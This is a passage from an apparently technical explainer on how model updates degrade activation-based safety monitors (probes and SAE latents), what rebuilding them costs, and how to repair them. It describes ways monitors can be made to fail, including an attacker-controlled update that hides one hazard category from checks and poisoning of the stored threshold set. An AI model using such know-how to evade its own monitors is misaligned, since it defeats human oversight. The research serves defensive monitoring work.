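| Update | Tests | False alarms, multiple of old rate | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 8 | 1.6 to 17.4 | −0.006 to +0.005 |
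| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both base | 1 | 3.2 | −0.0002 |
| OLMo 2 base to supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 5.9 | +0.003 |
| New release of a chat model | 4 | 0.06 to 2.3 | −0.004 to −0.001 |
| Later steps of post-training | 4 | 0.78 to 1.06 | −0.001 to +0.0004 |

False alarms at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The exact count is less certain than the overall pattern, because Shire and Kim chose these cut-offs after seeing their first results. Also, in four of the ten tests, the range across random splits includes a factor of 2.

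The groups differ in prompt format as well as starting model. In the base-to-chat tests, both models read prompts without chat formatting, while in the last two groups they read formatted ones. The OLMo 2 model switched from plain to formatted text during the update. The results also depend on which positions the probe reads. When Shire and Kim used only the last position instead of averaging over the prompt, the OLMo 2 rate no longer doubled, and two of the chat releases produced far fewer false alarms than before.

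Safety training seems to push the false-alarm rate further from its target than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral base model on general instructions and on two safety datasets, for the same number of steps. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the false-alarm rate missed its target by 5.4 to 7.0 times as much after safety training as after general instruction training. The errors didn't grow with more training, and the largest came after only 25 steps.

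The average activation had shifted almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.04 to 0.06 for the safety datasets. But the shift was large enough that even this small component raised many scores. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side. If so, making a model more cautious could cause its old monitor to raise more false alarms.

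Common checks can miss all of this. In the first nine tests, Shire and Kim applied a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria to every second layer. It flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Comparing the activations directly can also miss large changes in false alarms. On a standard measure of similarity, the activations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer tested, yet false alarms tripled.

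Even a direct count of false alarms depends on which harmless prompts the operator uses. After an update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the probe flagged 1.2 times as many ordinary harmless prompts as before, but 2.2 times as many harmless prompts from XSTest, which are innocent questions with alarming words. Users who ask such questions would notice a change that a general test set hardly shows.

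### Why some results look so much better than others

Much of the disagreement comes from which metric is used. Tsatsos judged probes reusable based on their AUROC, while Shire and Kim found that AUROC stayed just as steady even as false alarms multiplied. Both results can be true of the same probe. AUROC can also understate the damage even when the operator can choose a new threshold. In Duan's benchmark, harmful-request probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but their true-positive rate at a fixed 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

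Duan found large drops in AUROC itself, which the measure can't explain. One likely reason is that Duan's figures include all six layers, while Shire and Kim report results for the best layer. Shire and Kim's AUROC losses reached 0.106 at other layers.

The difference may also come from which token the probe reads. Duan's probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model starts to answer, where fine-tuning could easily change activations the most. Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt. When they read the last token instead, the OLMo 2 update changed AUROC by as much as −0.048, compared with +0.003 when they averaged. They also chose a new layer for that test, so the token position may not be the only cause.

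A third study shows that even similar experiments can give different results. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 of AUROC, averaged over six layers. Duan's refusal probes used the same source of prompts and one of the same models, but their median loss across all updates was 0.005. A few badly damaged layers can raise the mean loss that Bakker and Louizos report, but such outliers have little effect on a median. The fine-tuning data also differed, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

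Bakker and Louizos also found that after quantisation, their probes lost 0.023 to 0.036 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.002 to 0.003 on the 7-billion-parameter one. Probes that read the angles between an activation and a fixed set of example prompts, combined over several layers, were more stable. After fine-tuning, these lost at most 0.012 on the larger model and about 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller one.

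The starting checkpoint probably explains part of the pattern too. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference tuning and sometimes reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares, across training stages, the directions of probes that detect whether an OLMo model recognises it is being tested. The directions at all stages after supervised fine-tuning had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, or angles under 4 degrees. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with them (about 44 degrees) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32-billion one.

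*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar jump on OLMo 2 7B. Probe accuracy for information the model tracks in its context rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off.

Two anonymous submissions from October 2026, which Shire and Kim summarise, report similar results. In *Fighting the drift*, frozen probes fell behind newly trained ones mostly during the supervised stage, on OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. *The base case* set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. Later training preserved the ranking of prompts, but the false-alarm rate drifted. It drifted less when the update started from a model that had already received some post-training.

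*The base case* nevertheless concludes that probes trained on the base model withstand later training best. An operator may therefore have to choose between a probe that lasts and a threshold that doesn't shift. Either choice assumes that the new model was trained from the old one. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have activation vectors of the same length, the probes did no better than chance on trivia questions.

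### What should hold for sparse latents

A ReLU latent used on its own is a linear probe, so a shift in its scores changes its false-alarm rate as the calculation describes. The problem isn't limited to linear monitors. When Shire and Kim replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, false alarms still at least doubled in 7 of the 9 tests they repeated, compared with 8 for the linear probe.

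The reassuring results about ranking are less likely to carry over to SAE latents, because an SAE sets low scores to zero. Suppose a latent gives three harmful prompts raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, and three harmless ones 2, 0 and −1. Its AUROC is 0.89. An update then lowers every raw score by 3. A linear probe with these scores would keep its AUROC of 0.89, but the latent's activations become 2, 0 and 0 for the harmful prompts and 0 for all the harmless ones. With ties counted as half, its AUROC falls to 0.67, and changing the threshold cannot restore it.

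With TopK, a latent can also become inactive because another latent's score overtakes its own, as happened to the bomb-making latent in the earlier example. A linear probe's score isn't ranked against others, so tests on probes can't reveal this kind of failure.

Many SAE monitors use a latent's highest activation in the prompt, which makes them more sensitive to a shift. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens with independent, standard normal scores. To flag 1% of harmless prompts, the per-token threshold must be about 3.72. If an update raises every token's score by 1.3, each token's chance of passing the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.78%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged rises from 1% to 54%. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, but it could still be well above the 15% for a monitor with one score per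 prompt.

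## What does it cost to rebuild a monitor after each update?

If a monitor stops working properly after an update, the operator can rebuild it from scratch or repair only the part that failed. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the compute for a full rebuild would cost a few hundred dollars per monitored layer. Labelled test cases and people's time would probably cost more. Some repairs take only seconds of compute, but researchers have tested most of them on linear probes, not on SAE monitors.

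### The steps of a full rebuild

The operator first runs a large collection of text through the updated model, records the activation vectors at the monitored layer, and trains a new SAE on them. The operator then runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the SAE and ranks the latents by how well they separate the two groups. A language model describes the best candidates, and a person decides which ones to use. Finally, the operator tests the finished rule on new labelled cases and sets its threshold.

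| Step | Computing | Labels | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Most of the total | None | Which text to use |
| Train the SAE | Most of the rest | None | Dictionary size and sparsity |
| Find latents that track the hazard | Little | Harmful and harmless examples | What counts as harmful |
| Describe those latents | Little for a few hundred, a lot for all | None | Whether the descriptions are right |
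| Validate the rule | Little | New examples of each kind of hazard | Which kinds to test |
| Set the threshold | Little | Harmless examples | How many false alarms to accept |

Many labels on test prompts can be reused after an update, because a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. A model's own answers need new labels, because the updated model answers differently. In the safety tests in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, every model wrote its own completions, and Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, labeled each set. Relabeling would be harder for a deception monitor, since someone has to establish whether the new model was deceiving anyone.

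### An estimate for 8 billion parameters

Suppose the model's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, and the operator trains an SAE with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of entry and latent:

$$N = 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \approx 1.07 \times 10^9$$

Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. Producing the activations takes about two operations per model parameter and token, because the language model only runs forwards:

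$$C_{SAE} = 6 \times (1.07 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 5 \times 10^{19}$$

$$C_{act} = 2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20}$$

The total is about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would take 125 hours, or about $375 at an assumed $3 an hour.

Most of this compute goes to running the language model, not training the SAE. The model can stop at the monitored layer, so an SAE halfway through the network needs only about half of $C_{act}$. One pass can also supply activations for several layers or several SAEs. Training three more SAEs with different seeds would show whether the monitor's latents reappear reliably. This would add $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than doubling the total.

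Storing the activations for reuse would take about 131 terabytes at four bytes per entry. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than producing them again. After an update, however, the stored activations come from the old model, so the operator has to produce new ones.

Describing all the latents could take almost as much compute as the rest of the rebuild. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) generated and tested descriptions much as Paulo and Belrose did. Paulo and Belrose used 40 texts to describe each latent and 200 to test the description. If each text has 32 tokens, describing and testing 131,072 latents this way with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. An operator who first ranks the latents on labelled prompts and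 then describes only the best 500 needs 0.4% of that.

People then have to check the candidate latents. At five minutes each, checking 100 takes over eight hours, and that labor could easily cost more than the $375 of computing.

A linear probe on the same layer has 4,096 weights and a bias, so the SAE has about 262,000 times as many weights. Shire and Kim trained each of their probes on 4,000 labelled prompts. If each prompt has 100 tokens, producing the activations takes $6.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 16 seconds on the same chip, and fitting the probe adds very little. The probe needs labels but no latent descriptions. Testing how well an SAE monitor works also requires labels.

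### Published training costs

The estimate agrees well with Google DeepMind's figures. Lieberum and colleagues took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The team reports using 50.8% of the chips' capacity, so processing all 8 billion tokens would take $4.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations if each chip can do $1.23 \times 10^{14}$ per second. The formula gives $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ for Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 entries.

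Complete collections need much more compute and storage. The first Gemma Scope took about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B and 20 pebibytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind (2024). But it contains over 2,000 SAEs, so the average SAE took less than 0.01% of the model's training compute. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five models, Google DeepMind (2025) reports over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly 840 times the storage in the one-layer example.

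McDougall and colleagues still call comprehensive SAE suites costly compared with probes. That cost matters for research that traces a computation through the whole network, but a monitor that reads one layer doesn't need a suite.

The cost rises steeply with the size of the model. A hypothetical model might use 800 billion parameters per token and have activation vectors of 16,384 entries. With 2.1 million latents, as in OpenAI's dictionary, and 16 billion tokens, which Lieberum's team used for its largest dictionaries, the total is $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. At the same speed and price, that takes about 22,000 chip-hours, or nine days on 100 chips, and costs about $67,000.

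### Starting from the old dictionary

Fine-tuning an existing SAE takes less compute than training one from scratch. McDougall and colleagues did this for all the chat models in Gemma Scope 2. They took user prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma chat models answer them, and continued training each base model's SAE on the resulting conversations. They report faster convergence and more stable sparsity, but don't say how many training tokens this saved.

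Chen and colleagues measured the compute saved in a harder case, where the new model is larger than the old one. Starting from an SAE mapped over from Pythia-70M, they reached about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160M with 30–50% fewer operations than from a random start. Fitting the map took little compute, but for small dictionaries it took more than it saved. Their comparison assumes the activations are already stored. An operator who generates activations during training would also save compute on generating them, since training that stops after half the tokens needs only half the activations.

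This route makes the first two steps cheaper and leaves the other four unchanged.

### Resetting the threshold

The repair that takes the least compute changes only the monitor's threshold. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model, and picks the threshold that flags the desired share of them. With 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, this takes about four seconds on the chip in the example.

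When Shire and Kim reset the threshold in their first nine tests, which covered seven updates, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But a new threshold can't restore detection that the update has damaged. After the Mistral update that raised false alarms from 1% to 15%, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. A new threshold also can't help an SAE monitor catch prompts on which its chosen latent no longer fires.

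The number of stored prompts limits how strict the monitor can be. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten prompts lie above the threshold, and chance makes the true rate vary by about a third. With 5,000 prompts, it varies by about 14%. A 0.1% target needs 50,000 prompts for the same precision.

Write access to the stored set also matters. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored very highly. Those ten used up the 1% allowance, which pushed the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. The monitors then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

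Live traffic is a poor substitute for a stored set. One method sets the new threshold so that it flags the same share of traffic as before. This worked when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, keeping the flagged share constant required a higher threshold, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%.

A related repair recalculates the mean and spread that the monitor uses to standardise its inputs. Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking monitor standardises its SAE latents, so it is an obvious candidate for this repair. The new reference data must have the same mix of harmful and harmless examples as the old. Suppose harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones 2, and the original data contained equal numbers of each. The overall mean is 1, and subtracting it gives harmless prompts an average score of −1. If the operator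 recalculates the mean from harmless traffic alone, harmless prompts average 0 instead, and many more of them exceed the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, standardising on traffic that was 99% harmless left false alarms at 5 to 24 times the target.

### Realigning the activations

If the update has rotated the activations, the operator can try to undo the rotation. This requires running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finding a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation vector $h'_i$ back onto the old one, $h_i$:

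$$\min_A \sum_i \|A h'_i - h_i\|^2$$

The frozen monitor then takes $Ah'$ as input instead of $h'$. For vectors with 4,096 entries, $A$ has 16.8 million entries, and the SAE has 64 times as many weights. The operator can multiply $A$ into the SAE's encoder once, so running the monitor takes no extra compute.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, counting a repair if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. The results were much better than the criterion required. Probes for personal data returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and probes for harmful requests to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Shuffling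 the pairs, so that the map linked unrelated prompts, made the probes much worse.

These results concern ranking. Shire and Kim also measured false alarms at the old threshold, using a ridge map, which penalizes large entries in $A$, and a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect. In each of three groups of nine tests, every realigned probe met the AUROC criteria, as had every unrepaired probe. The false-alarm rate was more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 tests with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

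A map could preserve the ranking of scores but change the false-alarm and detection rates, for example by shrinking every score. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If the map shrinks every score to 80% of its value, AUROC stays at 0.92, but the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.2% and the detection rate falls from 37% to 18%. A realigned monitor therefore needs a new threshold, which the operator can set using the realigned scores of the stored harmless prompts.

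Neither study realigned an SAE. A map that repairs a probe might still leave a single-latent monitor unreliable, because small errors in the map can change which of several nearly tied latents TopK selects.

### Describing inputs by their relation to examples

Relative representations avoid the need for a map. The operator chooses a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describes each input by its angles to them:

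$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x) \cdot h(a_i)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_i)\|}$$

If a new model rotates or stretches all its activation vectors together, these angles stay the same. Suppose the bomb-making prompt is at (3, 4) and one anchor is at (1, 0), so the angle between them is 53 degrees. If the new model swaps the two coordinates, the prompt moves to (4, 3) and the anchor to (0, 1), and the angle is still 53 degrees. A probe trained on the angles can therefore work on both models.

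Bakker and Louizos used 300 to 600 anchors and joined the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. Moving a probe to another model required only one pass over the anchors, without labels. This worked well for some tasks. For example, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the correct answers to exam questions from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter one with an AUROC of 0.948. A probe trained directly on the larger model reached 0.960.

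Safety monitoring transferred less well. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, AUROC averaged 0.949 for probes used on their own model and 0.864 for probes transferred from another. For probes transferred to Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers had left out when choosing probes, AUROC was 0.630 and 0.575. Those two figures are uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. The failure is clearer for probes that predict whether a maths solution will be correct. Transferred probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS, barely better than chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probes couldn't detect it. Bakker and Louizos also found that transfer reduced detection at a fixed 10% false-alarm rate more than it reduced AUROC.

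This method replaces SAE latents with angles to example prompts, so an operator who chose an SAE for its readable latents would lose them. Kim and colleagues' shared space does keep a common set of latents for compatible models, but they report AUROC and don't measure false alarms at a fixed threshold.

### How often the bill comes due

Leading developers replace their models within months. Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by September it had published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Updates are more frequent than these dates show, since developers also release smaller ones in between. A model can also change before its release. Anthropic trained its SAE for Claude Mythos Preview on a snapshot from post-training, so the finished model may already have differed from that snapshot.

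Even with a full rebuild every month, computing for the 8-billion-parameter example would cost about $4,500 a year per monitored layer. For the hypothetical large model, it would cost about $800,000, and each rebuild would take nine days on 100 chips before anyone had chosen a latent or tested the rule. The delay may matter more than the money, because the operator has to postpone the release, run the new model without the monitor, or rely on a quicker stopgap, most obviously a linear probe.

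### A maintenance sequence

No published study has tested a complete maintenance routine on an SAE monitor. The evidence from probes and dictionaries supports starting with the step that needs the fewest resources and moving to more demanding steps only if the monitor still fails its tests.

1. Before the update, store harmless prompts, including innocent ones with alarming words, and labelled harmful prompts of every kind the monitor should catch. Restrict who can change either set, and keep the old model available for realignment.
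2. Run both sets through the updated model and count false alarms and misses separately for each kind of hazard.
3. If false alarms are off target, reset the threshold on the harmless prompts and count the misses again.
4. If the monitor now misses too much, realign the activations, set a new threshold and repeat the tests.
5. If that fails, fit a new rule to the old SAE's latents using the labelled prompts.
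6. Retrain the dictionary only if the new rule fails too.

Counting false alarms on stored harmless prompts is a good first test. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, this count flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the others. A rough estimate from the mean and spread of the scores did about as well, but it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. An SAE latent is zero on most harmless prompts, so the direct count suits it better.

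Testing with harmless prompts can't show whether a monitor has stopped detecting one category of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss a single category. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC check or the estimate from harmless scores. A test with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught every such case, although they designed that test after seeing the attack. Feature absorption can accidentally create a similar gap when the dictionary changes.

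The kind of update determines where the operator should look first:

| Update | What to check | When to retrain the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | False alarms and misses on a small sample | Rarely |
| Pruning | The same on the full sets, plus the number of active latents per token | If many latents have stopped firing |
| Fine-tuning, or a new release built on the old model | Every kind of hazard, and new answers if the monitor reads answers | If a new rule on the old latents fails |
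| Base model to chat model | The same, in the new prompt format | Often worth fine-tuning the old dictionary on chats |
| Newly pretrained model | Everything | Always, unless a tested map or shared space exists |

Duan likewise recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation, and suggests using predicted losses to decide which to test first. That could help an operator with hundreds of monitors or few labelled cases, but retesting a single monitor takes only seconds of computing.

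Before retraining the SAE, the operator should check whether it is causing the problem. One way is to train a linear probe on the updated model's raw activations and another on the old SAE's reconstruction of them. If only the first probe works, the old SAE is discarding information the monitor needs, and fine-tuning or replacing it may help. If both work, the old SAE still preserves the information, and the operator needs a better rule. If both fail, a new SAE at that layer probably won't help, and the operator should try another layer or collect better labels.
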